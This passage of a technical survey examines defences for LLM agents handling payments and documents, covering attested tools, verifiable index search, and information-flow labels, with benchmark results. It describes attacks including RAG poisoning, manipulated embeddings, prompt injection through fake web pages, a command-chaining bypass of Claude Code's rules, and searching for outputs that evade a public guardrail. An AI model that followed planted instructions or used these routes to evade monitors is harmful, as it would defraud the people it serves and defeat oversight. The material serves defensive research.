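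How recently the check was made matters a great deal. Ding and colleagues varied the maximum age of the appraisals a gate would accept, and simulated attacks that exploited the delay. A limit of 50 milliseconds blocked all the attacks, 500 milliseconds blocked 60 per cent and five seconds blocked none. They chose the attack delays themselves, so the exact limits won't carry over to real systems. But the result suggests that evidence collected when a connection opens is a poor basis for trusting a call made much later.

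With attestation simulated locally, the full design raised the 95th-percentile time for a normal call from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. Real hardware would probably add more delay. The design does not cover prompt injection or any dependency that the server neither declares nor routes through the gate.

Vendors make broader claims. In June 2026 OPAQUE (2026) announced Confidential MCP, which it described as the first verifiable implementation of the protocol, with evidence of every tool call. The announcement includes no test results, and the cMCP gateway described earlier doesn't yet cover the tool server's response. The exchange-rate server behind the gateway would therefore remain an unmeasured source unless someone attested it separately.

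With an attested rate server and a receipt, the bank would know that approved code took 0.94 from a named feed. The tool's operator couldn't secretly add a margin to each rate, and a thief who broke into the server couldn't replace the program without the next check failing. The bank would still have to trust the feed, or compare the rate with another source.

### Proving that an index searched correctly

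The operator of a document index can mislead an agent without altering any documents. For example, the operator can return the five favourable delivery reports and withhold the complaints, or end the search early to save computing time and miss the best match.

The owner of the documents can prevent this by committing to the index, which means publishing a short digest that fixes its contents. Many indexes arrange passages as a graph in which each passage has links to others with similar embeddings. A search starts at a fixed passage and follows the links towards the question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, describe a simple way to make this search verifiable:

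1. The owner computes a hash for each passage i in the graph: Hᵢ = H(IDᵢ ‖ linksᵢ ‖ embeddingᵢ).
2. The owner combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs its root together with the starting point.
3. The operator runs the search and returns the entry for every passage it examined, plus the other hashes needed to recompute the root.
4. The client recomputes the root, then repeats the search on the returned entries. It accepts only if it gets the same result and never needs an entry that the operator left out.

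The root proves that each entry belongs to the committed index. Repeating the search proves that the operator followed the agreed method, so an operator that suppressed a complaint would fail at step 4.

These proofs can be large. With embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the proof was 77.6 MB, and 93 per cent of that was the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues replaced the embeddings with short commitments and combined the proofs of many distance calculations into one, which cut data transfer time by up to 99.2 per cent.

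*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof instead, so the client can check the search without seeing the rest of the index. The system produced a proof in 0.8 seconds for an index of one million items and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. The proof for the smaller index was 16.5 kB and took 40 milliseconds to verify. These times are short enough for an agent that makes a few important searches.

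*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) publishes a commitment to each version of the index and creates a proof only when someone challenges a result. A bank could use this in a dispute weeks after the search. The alternative is to run the index in a TEE, but Qiu and colleagues point out that a TEE has to protect every search, whether or not anyone later questions it, and that the client has to trust the hardware vendor.

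All these methods prove that the operator ran the agreed search, but not that the result is balanced. If the five favourable reports have the embeddings closest to the agent's question, a correctly run index returns those five with a valid proof.

### The embedding may not match the text

Authenticating an embedding doesn't help if the embedding misrepresents its passage. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines signed packages of text and precomputed embeddings. A dishonest publisher could give a harmless-looking passage an embedding that causes it to be retrieved for unrelated questions. The signature would be valid, and a person who read the text would find nothing wrong.

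A verifier can recompute each embedding, but computers round numbers differently, so it has to tolerate small differences. The publisher can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the right passage lies at an angle of 40 degrees from the question and the runner-up at 43, a margin of three degrees. If the verifier accepts embeddings that are up to four degrees off, the publisher can move the runner-up to 39 degrees and put it first. In general, the attack works when

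θ(runner-up) − θ(right passage) < α

where α is the largest deviation that the verifier accepts.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance by comparing compressed and full-precision versions of a small embedding model. With that tolerance, 98 to 100 per cent of queries were open to this attack. On a small computer running a local language model, an attack within that tolerance lowered the share of correct answers from 0.75 to 0.39. Their remedy was to have the verifier compute its own compressed codes instead of using the publisher's. Attestation could also help, because the bank would know that approved code had computed each embedding from its text.

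### A faithful index can hold a planted document

Suppose the owner's collection is D and an attacker gets a false document d into it before the owner signs the root. The owner then commits to

D′ = D ∪ {d}

Every proof from then on is about D′. If d is the best match for the agent's question, a correct search has to return it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines poisoning this way. Avramov and colleagues guarantee only a correct search of the committed index and treat its quality as a separate matter, while Zhou and colleagues assume an honest owner.

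The commitment keeps out a document that the operator adds after the owner has signed. But each update to the collection needs a new root, and Qiu and colleagues leave the application to decide which version is authorised.

A private collection isn't necessarily safe. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties among the ways outside text gets in. It also cites earlier work in which a single planted document was enough to produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

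The owner could restrict the index to approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this with a list of approved hashes. The filter was the most effective defence tested and kept out every passage from unlisted documents. However, it couldn't distinguish a planted document from a genuine new amendment, and users of a regulation database need new amendments most.

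The filter also ran too late. The indexing software had already extracted descriptions of the things an unlisted amendment mentioned. In 14 of 16 measurable cases, those descriptions carried the amendment's wording to the model, even though the filter withheld its passages. A company that wants to rely on such a list therefore has to apply it before indexing. Someone also has to decide which new documents belong on the list, and that person can be deceived or dishonest.

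### Attested peers

If the procurement agent is attested, the paying agent can verify that the message came from the approved model, prompt and code, and that the cloud company hosting the procurement agent didn't alter the message. The two agents don't need matching hardware. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets enclaves on Intel and AMD machines attest to each other. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single identity.

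The paying agent can verify the procurement agent's measured parts, M, but the procurement agent's message also depends on that agent's context, which may contain web pages, emails and messages from other agents.

Suppose a dishonest supplier never ships an order and sets up a fake courier page that reports delivery. Three attested agents work for the company:

1. A tracking agent reads the page w and sends the message m₁: "Order delivered on 12 March."
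2. The procurement agent compares m₁ with its list of orders and sends m₂: "The goods have arrived."
3. The paying agent reads m₂ and issues the payment order a.

To give attestation the best chance, let each agent include what it read and what it sent in its evidence. Leaving out the invoice and exchange rate for simplicity, the three pieces of evidence are

E₁ = Sign_k₁(H(M₁), H(n₁, w, m₁))

E₂ = Sign_k₂(H(M₂), H(n₂, m₁, m₂))

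E₃ = Sign_k₃(H(M₃), H(n₃, m₂, a))

The bank checks E₁, E₂ and E₃. The signatures are valid, the measurements match their reference values and the nonces are fresh. The same m₁ appears in E₁ and E₂, and the same m₂ in E₂ and E₃, so nobody changed either message in transit, but the company then pays 4,512 francs for goods it never received.

No agent malfunctioned here, because the page contained a false fact and no planted instruction. If it had contained an instruction, one of the three models might have ignored it, but the evidence would look just as good if none did.

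The evidence would at least let an investigator trace the payment back to w. If the tracking agent had attested only its code and its message, the investigator could trace the payment only as far as m₁. Even this would go beyond current practice, since Forough and colleagues list attestation for chains of several agents among the open problems.

The chain also hides how weak the original source was. The message "The goods have arrived" reads the same whether it came from a warehouse scan or a stranger's web page. A developer who programs the paying agent to trust attested peers more than web pages could make the fraud easier, because the web page's claim reaches the agent as a message from an attested peer.

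### How far the boundary moves

The same thing happens with tools, indexes and peers. Let S be the set of attested components and B(S) the outside sources that feed them directly. Attesting one of these sources, u, changes the boundary to

B(S ∪ {u}) = (B(S) without u) ∪ (the sources of u that lie outside S ∪ {u})

In words, u leaves the boundary and its own unattested sources take its place.

Attesting a component can reduce the number of unmeasured sources, increase it or leave it unchanged. Attesting an exchange-rate tool with one feed replaces one unmeasured source, the tool, with another, the feed. Attesting a procurement agent that reads only an attested database removes one unmeasured source and adds none. Attesting a web search tool removes the tool as an unmeasured source but adds the billions of pages it searches.

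The company can repeat this step until it reaches things that have no code to measure, such as a clerk typing in an amount, the air around a thermometer, or a stranger writing a web page. Attesting the thermometer's software wouldn't reveal that someone was holding a lighter to the thermometer. BIND's definition of genuine data also stopped there, with primitive data.

With each step, the bank also needs reference values for more programs and has to keep up with their updates. It may have to trust another hardware maker, and a bug in any one of the attested sources can corrupt what the agent reads.

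### Closed settings

These drawbacks can be worth accepting when only a few people and devices feed data into the attested systems and the company knows who and what they are. Suppose the paying agent accepts confirmation of delivery only from an attested warehouse database, and the database accepts entries only from attested scanners. The fake courier page can no longer cause a payment. The supplier would have to bribe one of the four clerks who use the scanners, or put the right label on an empty box. The company can guard against both by having a second clerk open the boxes for expensive orders.

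Instrument readings can work the same way. In a hospital laboratory, an attested analyser could send its results to an attested database that a medical agent reads. Attestation would not cover the blood sample, the physical sensor or the people who label the tubes, but the laboratory can test the analyser on a sample with a known value and have a second person check the labels. Nobody could run comparable checks on every author on the open web.

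A closed document collection can also work if it changes slowly. If a regulator issues three amendments a month, a named employee can compare each one with the regulator's official copy before adding it to the index. The employee might still make a mistake, but the company can check who approved the amendment and review that decision.

An internal database is closed only if outsiders can't write to it. The two-cent payment to the bunq account put a stranger's text into a bank's own records. A company can find such openings by listing everyone who can write to each field. An outsider can insert little into a field that holds only a quantity between 0 and 10,000, but a free-text comment can carry a false claim or a planted instruction through any number of attested systems.

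## Can information-flow labels keep untrusted inputs from steering actions?

Information-flow labels can stop an untrusted document from causing a payment even if the document has fooled the model. Code outside the model labels each input with how far to trust it, attaches that label to anything the agent computes from the input, and checks the label before each action. However, the simplest version of this rule also stops the agent from paying genuine invoices. The designs in this section try to allow those payments while still blocking fraudulent ones.

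### How labels combine

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives each piece of data an integrity label for how far to trust its origin and a confidentiality label for who may see it. The possible labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels combine into one definite label.

The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, with "untrusted" below "trusted". When the agent computes something from several inputs, the result is only as trusted as the least trusted of them:

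int(result) = min(int(input 1), …, int(input n))

A summary of a trusted contract and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. Larger lattices can contain labels that have no order between them, such as "from supplier A" and "from supplier B". Data that combines the two gets the highest label below both.

For confidentiality, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a lattice in which each label is the set of people who may read the data. The result may go only to people who may read every input:

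readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(input n)

Suppose the company and the supplier may both read an invoice, but only the company may read its supplier list. If the agent combines the invoice with the list, only the company may read the result.

Before each tool call, a reference monitor, like the one in Nexus but placed between the model and its tools, compares the labels with the tool's requirements. It allows the call only if

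int(call) ≥ required(tool) and recipients(tool) ⊆ readers(call)

where the labels of the call combine those of everything that could have influenced it. A web search might accept untrusted input, while a bank transfer might require trusted input. Tools also add a label of their own to what they return, since a search of the public web brings back untrusted text even if the query was trusted.

The model takes no part in this check, so the wording of a planted instruction makes no difference to it.

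### Why the paying agent stops paying

Suppose the company trusts its user's requests and its exchange-rate tool, but no document from outside. Anything in the context could influence the model's next output, so the scaffold gives the whole context a single label. The invoice run then goes as follows:

1. The context starts with the system prompt and the user's request, and is trusted.
2. The agent opens the supplier's PDF. The minimum of "trusted" and "untrusted" is "untrusted", so the context is now untrusted.
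3. The exchange-rate tool returns 0.94. This value is trusted, but the context stays untrusted.
4. The procurement agent's message arrives, and again the label stays the same.
5. The agent proposes the transfer. The bank-transfer tool requires trusted input, so the monitor refuses.

This is the low-water-mark model from the earlier research, applied to a context. The refusal is correct if a thief altered the PDF, but the monitor also refuses genuine invoices, because the label depends on the PDF's source, not its contents. Reading trusted data afterwards doesn't help, because the minimum can't rise again.

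*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this problem, called over-tainting or label creep, is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. A program's code shows which data a result depends on, but in a language model every earlier message could in theory have affected the next tool call. One untrusted email can therefore block actions that have nothing to do with it.

The strict rule is meant to enforce noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the protected outputs. This is stricter than the company wants, because the payment should change if the supplier bills 5,000 euros instead of 4,800. A useful design has to let the invoice affect the payment in some ways but not in others.

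### Planning before reading

One solution is for the agent to plan before it reads anything untrusted. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction planted in a PDF, for example. The planning model refers to the quarantined model's results by variable name, so it can put the variable "account" into a transfer without seeing the account number.

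CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this pattern. As Girrens and Wang describe it, it works like this:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool has run. For the paying agent, the program might open the invoice, extract the account number and amount, convert the amount and order the transfer.
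2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from a text, the quarantined model extracts it.
3. Each value carries what CaMeL calls capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the capabilities of its arguments.

An instruction planted in the PDF can't add a step that emails a stranger, because the program was finished before the agent opened the file. But the PDF still supplies the account number. Whether a forged number gets through depends on the transfer tool's policy, which could require account numbers to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on many individually written policies being correct and complete.

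Their own system, SPA, also fixes the whole plan in advance but writes it in a much smaller language. A plan can only fetch stored data, call a tool, pass text to the quarantined model, display something, branch or loop. These limits let a checker follow every label through the plan before anything runs. If any step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the planner revise it, because repeated revision could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

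The checker also covers the implicit flows that Jaeger and colleagues asked about in BIND. Suppose the plan says "if the procurement message confirms delivery, pay the supplier". The account number and amount could both be trusted, and the untrusted message would still determine whether the payment happens. SPA therefore includes the condition in the label of every step inside the branch:

int(step) = min(int(condition), int(arguments))

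With an untrusted condition, the payment fails the check.

SPA is designed for agents that keep data between requests. In its main example, a user asks for an invoice from Acme on Monday and tells the agent to pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice's account number with an "untrusted" label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the stored item, such as its format and the reason for fetching it. If the plan uses the number, the label comes back with it, so a forged account number stays untrusted.

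### Letting the agent look as it goes

Other designs let the agent plan step by step, as most agents do, and try to limit how much its label degrades when it reads untrusted inputs.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels each message, each stored variable and the context. If a tool result would lower the context's label, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES records the format as part of the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text. If the agent needs to see the contents, it can open the variable, but this lowers the context's label.

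RTBAS, proposed by Zhong and colleagues, keeps one conversation history and labels its parts. Before each step, a screener selects the parts relevant to that step, and the scaffold hides the rest from the model. The label of the next call depends only on the parts left visible. If the user asks the paying agent to add a meeting to the calendar, the screener can hide the invoice, and RTBAS allows the calendar entry. The payment needs the invoice, so RTBAS asks the user to confirm the payment.

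One of the two screeners is a second language model. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The scores are informative but far from conclusive. In a test on 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls, between 74 and 86 per cent of the scores for unrelated inputs were below 0.2, but so were 14 per cent of the scores for related inputs when the agent was GPT-4o and 44 per cent when it was Claude. If the screener hides something relevant, the agent may fail at its task, but the hidden text can't mislead it. However, the screener still has to read the untrusted text, which might influence what it hides.

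*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes Elba, a system that enforces the rules through a programming language. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, whose types can state which actions a program may take and what kind of data it handles. Elba checks the types before it runs anything, and a program that breaks the rules doesn't compile.

The first example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Only one function can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and it does so by fetching the entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts nothing else, so the agent can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. In a test with 100 topics, an ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while Elba made no such errors in 925.

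The company could protect payments in the same way. It would define a type for approved accounts, make a lookup in its supplier register the only way to create a value of that type, and write a transfer function that accepts only that type. Text in a PDF could then never cause a transfer to an account outside the register.

Elba enforces its trust rules with LIO, an existing Haskell library. Each running program has a current label, which falls when the program reads untrusted data. LIO stops the program if it then tries to write somewhere that requires more trust. To avoid this, the main agent can hand the reading to a sub-agent, whose result comes back sealed with its own label. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent keeps its tools, but it can use them only as far as its lowered label allows. The agent can therefore develop its plan as it reads.

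### Checking each part of an action

Untrusted context makes only some parts of an action dangerous. In a payment with an account number, an amount, an approval and a reference text, only the reference text can safely contain anything. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore sets separate requirements for each field of a tool call. Its system, CXI, lets the model read freely and propose any action, and a gate then allows or blocks it.

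Untrusted text can get through the gate in a few controlled ways. Trusted code can check a value and release it for one field. For the paying agent, it could look up the account number in the supplier register and release it for the account field only. The system can also copy untrusted text into a field that has no effect of its own, such as the payment reference. The reference counts as untrusted again if another agent later reads it. This is right for the two-cent payment to the bunq account, where the text did harm only once an assistant read it. For inputs such as program code or database commands, a validator works out what the command would do in the system's current state and approves that exact effect.

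CXI also checks whether the action should happen at all. Even if every field is correct, a planted sentence could lead the agent to pay the same invoice twice. Each action therefore requires a single-use permission. The system ties this permission to a digest of the complete action so that nobody can change a field after the check.

The hard part is knowing what influenced a field. A tool's name may come from the company's own list, but if an untrusted PDF led the model to choose that tool, the choice is still untrusted. If the company runs the model itself, it can generate each protected field from a prompt that omits the untrusted text. If an outside service runs the model, CXI can control and record only what it sends to the model for each field.

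*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks a call just before the tool runs. It keeps a graph of where each argument came from and looks for paths from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. It also compares the call's effects with a permission derived only from the user's request. This permission can limit the purpose, arguments, budget and time, and the model can't widen it, whatever it has read.

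In the strict form of PACE, a call has to pass both checks. Li and colleagues tested a looser form, in which a call that fails the path check can still run if its effects are within the user's permission. An experiment with the model Qwen-3.8-27B on a subset of AgentDojo shows why. With no defence, 37.4 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8 per cent of its tasks. The path check alone stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 13.6 per cent of its tasks. The permission check alone also stopped all the attacks, and the agent completed 64.6 per cent of its tasks. Over-tainting therefore accounted for most of the loss. The tested system avoids that loss by allowing some calls that the path check would have blocked, but it no longer guarantees separation for those calls.

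### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems were tested on AgentDojo, whose tasks involve office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. The table gives results from the three 2026 studies that compare task completion with their checks to completion without them or by an undefended agent. Li and colleagues report results for the most successful group of attacks for each model.

| Study, benchmark and model | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
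|---|---|---|---|
| Girrens and Wang, AgentDojo 1.2.2, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA, label checks off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| | SPA, label checks on | 0% | 29.0% |
| Girrens and Wang, AgentDojo-MQ, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA, label checks off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| | SPA, label checks on | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AgentDojo Slack tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | Elba, policies off | 0% | 18 of 21 |
| | Elba, policies on | 0% | 10 of 21 |
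| | CaMeL, policies off | 0% | 15 of 21 |
| | CaMeL, policies on | 0% | 5 of 21 |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | No defence | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| | PACE | 0% | 59.7% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | No defence | 100% | 73.8% |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% |

Only rows from the same study and model are comparable. The two studies that tested CaMeL used different models, tasks and attacks, and both promoted a rival system.

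Turning on the label checks cut the number of tasks SPA completed by nearly half. About 53 per cent of runs stopped at the check, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required more trust. The checks added little security, because SPA's separation of planning from reading had already stopped almost every attack. AgentDojo-MQ, which Girrens and Wang built, splits each task into several requests so that later ones reuse earlier results. Two of the attacks it counted as successful with the checks on came from runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

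In the Slack tests no attack succeeded under any condition, so those rows show only what the policies cost.

The older results come from two 2025 systems, FIDES and RTBAS. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8 per cent more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic planner did. Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented all the targeted attacks and reduced task completion by less than 2 per cent under attack.

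In Santos-Grueiro's evaluation of CXI, 199 of 720 AgentDojo runs completed their tasks safely, but those runs cover six conditions, so this isn't the full system's completion rate. In his more informative test with coding agents, CXI safely completed 231 of 400 tasks and allowed no unauthorised actions. Of the other 169 runs, 73 produced output that the system couldn't parse, 61 lacked an authorised effect, and 35 carried out an authorised action that didn't solve the task.

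### Who assigns the labels?

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool requires, and the guarantees hold only if those decisions are right. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that incorrect policies can reject safe plans or admit unsafe ones.

Labeling mistakes are easy to make. If bunq had applied a single "trusted" label to its own transaction records, the phishing text in the payment description would have got through, so the bank would need to label that field separately.

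Writing these policies takes work. Santos-Grueiro's covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and an initial review found 18 problems. For example, some policies accepted approval in ordinary prose, and some treated text as harmless when it could have an effect. He resolved the problems that would have prevented use, but warns that policies written by other people would need their own review.

A test by Li and colleagues, a rival team, suggests how much configuration may matter. They ran Qwen-3.8-27B with FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use the web. Attacks succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time with FIDES and 19.0 per cent without it, and the agent with FIDES completed none of its tasks. The policies may have suited the benchmark badly, or Li's team may have set FIDES up poorly.

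Labels have the advantage that people can read, test and correct the policy, which is a limited piece of text, whereas nobody can do that for a model's reaction to every possible sentence. Checking and correcting the policy seems manageable for an agent with four tools that pays invoices, but it is much harder for a general assistant to which users keep adding tools.

### When the plan depends on the document

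A plan made in advance can't cover everything. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same tool calls and final answer solve it whatever the data say. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data are d, the condition is

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

with the intersection taken over all the data d that the agent might encounter. Moving this month's invoices to an archive folder is data independent, since the same call works whatever the invoices contain. Their example of the opposite is a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the agent can't choose its actions before it has read the list.

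Labels allow the agent to follow the list if only the user can write to it, because the list is then trusted. If strangers can add entries, following the list lets them choose the agent's actions, which the labels are meant to prevent, and a better planner can't resolve that conflict.

Many tasks fall in between, and for these it helps if the agent can read data before deciding what to do. With policies on, Elba completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. The result for Opus 4.7 without attacks rests on only 21 tasks, but the difference was also clear under attack. When the benchmark planted direct instructions, Elba completed 52 of 105 tasks and CaMeL 24, a difference of 27 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 35). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Elba's ability to write new code in response to what it reads. Elba still failed more than half of the tasks,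 and it took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

### Endorsement by code, a model or a person

Endorsement is a deliberate step that raises the trust label of data after a check. The paying agent can use it to get a genuine invoice past the monitor, but it is also an obvious target for a thief.

Code is the safest endorser of untrusted values when it can check them. If the account number on the invoice matches the supplier's entry in the register and the amount matches the purchase order, the scaffold can mark both values as trusted and the payment goes through. A forged account number fails the lookup however convincing the PDF is. The lookup also fails when a supplier has really changed banks, so someone has to check when it fails.

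A model is a weaker endorser because the text it reads can mislead it. A fixed format limits what an attacker can do with a wrong answer. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker two possible outcomes, while a free 18-digit field gives 10¹⁸. But if the question is whether the goods have arrived, a dishonest supplier needs only a false "yes". SPA rejects so many plans partly because it doesn't let its quarantined model endorse anything.

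A person can judge things that code can't, but Zhong and colleagues warn that users who face constant requests may approve them without reading, and they criticise OpenAI's custom GPTs for requiring confirmation of every tool call. RTBAS requires confirmation only when the labels don't permit the call. That works well if such calls are rare, but the paying agent would need confirmation for every payment, because each one depends on a document from outside. A clerk who approves forty payments a day could easily miss one changed digit. The company would do better to have code endorse payments to known accounts and send only new accounts to the clerk.

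### Wrong values that pass the checks

Even a careful endorsement can let bad values through. If the company accepts any amount up to the limit on the purchase order, a dishonest supplier can bill for the full limit whatever it delivered. The company then overpays, even though the thief gets nothing.

Data with a correct label can also be wrong or misleading. The monitor accepts a false rate if it comes from a trusted exchange-rate tool. It also accepts a one-sided selection of delivery reports if the company's own staff wrote them all.

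Labels help with messages from other agents. If the tracking agent and the procurement agent in the fake courier example had each passed on the label of what they had read, the paying agent would have received "The goods have arrived" marked as untrusted. This requires all three agents to use compatible labels and apply them honestly. Otherwise, a company can treat every message from another agent as untrusted, as CXI does.

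Santos-Grueiro also audited the quality of work that had passed his gate. All 40 tasks were properly authorised, but 11 of the results needed further review, for instance because the agent had left out a test.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, a monitor that looks only at labels gives the attacker nothing to reword.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by assuming that the attack on the model always succeeds. Whenever a sub-agent read a planted instruction, they deleted its real task and left it with only the attacker's text. With the policies off, 310 of 735 attacks succeeded with Opus 4.7, and fewer did with three other models. With the policies on, none succeeded with any of the four. This is strong evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model, but weaker evidence about the policies, because the benchmark's attacks had fixed goals.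 A real attacker would look for a source with the wrong label, a careless endorsement, or something harmful that the policies allow.

Li and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to PACE, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets. The attacker reached 21 targets when the agent had no defence and none when PACE was active, so the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its success rate against PACE is 11.4 per cent. The search covered only one model, and it did not test harmful actions within the user's permission, because all 30 targets were actions outside it.

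Attacks stored in an agent's memory have been tested less. Girrens and Wang concede that the attack they used rarely takes this route. When they gave the planner direct access to stored values, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, but an attack designed to exploit memory might succeed much more often.

### Labels and current products

The product controls these papers describe are coarser than labels. According to Zhou and colleagues, commercial systems commonly restrict an agent to certain folders and network connections. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds rules that match the text of each command. In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code checked only the first of several joined commands against these rules, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one. Google's Chrome limits which websites an agent may read or change, so it at least takes the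 data's origin into account.

These measures are easier to introduce, since nobody has to label every input, and they probably interfere with fewer tasks. But restricting folders and websites can't protect the paying agent from a forged invoice, because the agent has to open invoices and send money to do its job. A company that wants labels can start from the FIDES code and tutorial that Microsoft has published.

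## Can a remote party verify that the labels and rules were enforced?

The company can check its own reference monitor, but the bank has only the company's word that the monitor is running with the agreed rules and that the agent can't bypass them. Attestation can supply evidence for this, because a monitor is ordinary code whose digest the company can give the bank in advance.

Combining the two techniques shifts the subject of the evidence to a monitor. The bank learns that measured code stood between the transfer and its inputs (the invoice, the exchange rate and the procurement message), and that this code lets only certain transfers through. It learns nothing about the inputs themselves. PRIMA, by Jaeger and colleagues, did the same for whole programs, and this approach derives from it.

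### A claim for the paying agent

Suppose the company and the bank agree that no payee may come from an untrusted source unless it is on a list of approved accounts, R. Let T(c) be the transfers that reach the bank when the agent's context is c. The claim is then

for every context c and every transfer a in T(c): int(payee(a)) = trusted, or payee(a) ∈ R

Two runs with different invoices can still produce the same evidence, but this no longer matters for the rule, because the rule holds for every context.

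*MemLineage* (2026) describes rules of this kind, which specify the classes of source that may supply each parameter of a tool call. In a small demonstration on calls modeled on bank payments, the gate replaced an attacker's recipient or amount with a value from a trusted bill, and blocked the call if no such value existed.

For the claim to hold, the evidence has to cover much more than the monitor:

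| What the evidence must cover | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The monitor's code | The monitor could allow every call |
| The rules it loads | The company could load looser ones |
| The approved list, or the key that signs it | Someone could add a thief's account |
| The code and settings that label inputs | The scaffold could mark the PDF as trusted |
| The code that passes labels on | The account number could lose its label on the way to the transfer |
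| Any code that endorses data | It could raise a label without a check |
| The operating system and the agent's isolation | The agent could change the monitor or contact the bank directly |

The bank also needs to know that this particular transfer passed through this monitor. As in Town Crier, the evidence can show that the monitor created a signing key s inside the TEE. The bank then accepts only transfers signed with s. The monitor has to keep s secret from the agent, or the agent could sign a transfer that the monitor never checked.

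The table omits the model's weights and the system prompt. If the monitor and the labels don't depend on the model, the claim holds whichever model the agent uses. This is useful because many agents call a model on an outside service, and Grigor and colleagues consider it typically infeasible to move such a service into a TEE. But if a model screens or endorses inputs, it becomes part of the enforcement, so the evidence has to cover it too.

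A simpler rule, that every payee must be on the approved list, needs no labels, because the monitor can look up an account number without any record of where it came from. The three attested systems that follow enforce rules closer to this one.

### Proof-of-guardrail

Jin and colleagues attest a filter, or guardrail, that checks an agent's work. Their construction has four steps:

1. The developer puts a published guardrail g into a wrapper program f, whose code is also public, and the TEE measures f when it starts.
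2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent as secret data, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent.
3. The wrapper runs a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. The agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs pass through this server, which applies g.
4. For a request x and a reply r, the TEE signs the measurement of f together with H(x, r).

The tests ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower. In the slowest comparison, a reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the evidence added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine used for the enclave cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold everything in memory.

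Besides altering the guardrail's code, Jin and colleagues changed a random byte of the evidence in 100 trials and the reply shown to the user in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki, which checks facts, missed 19 per cent of the false examples and rejected 39 per cent of the true ones. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. The guardrail is also public, so a dishonest developer can search for replies that get past it. In their example, a financial news agent gives false advice with a valid proof attached.

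The signed data covers the request and the reply, but not the tool results the agent read in between. In the version that attaches evidence to chat messages, the signed data doesn't cover the request either, so a developer could present a genuine reply as the answer to a different question.

### Omega

Omega, the system that Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe, attests rules about actions. Its Trusted Agent Platform, mentioned earlier, runs the agents in one protected virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP, with an Nvidia H100 for the model. AMD's hardware can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega's design uses three:

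- Level 0 holds a small program that takes part in measuring the rest at start-up and controls which memory the other levels may use.
- Level 1 holds the orchestrator, which starts the agents and checks their calls, and the code that manages storage and the graphics processor.
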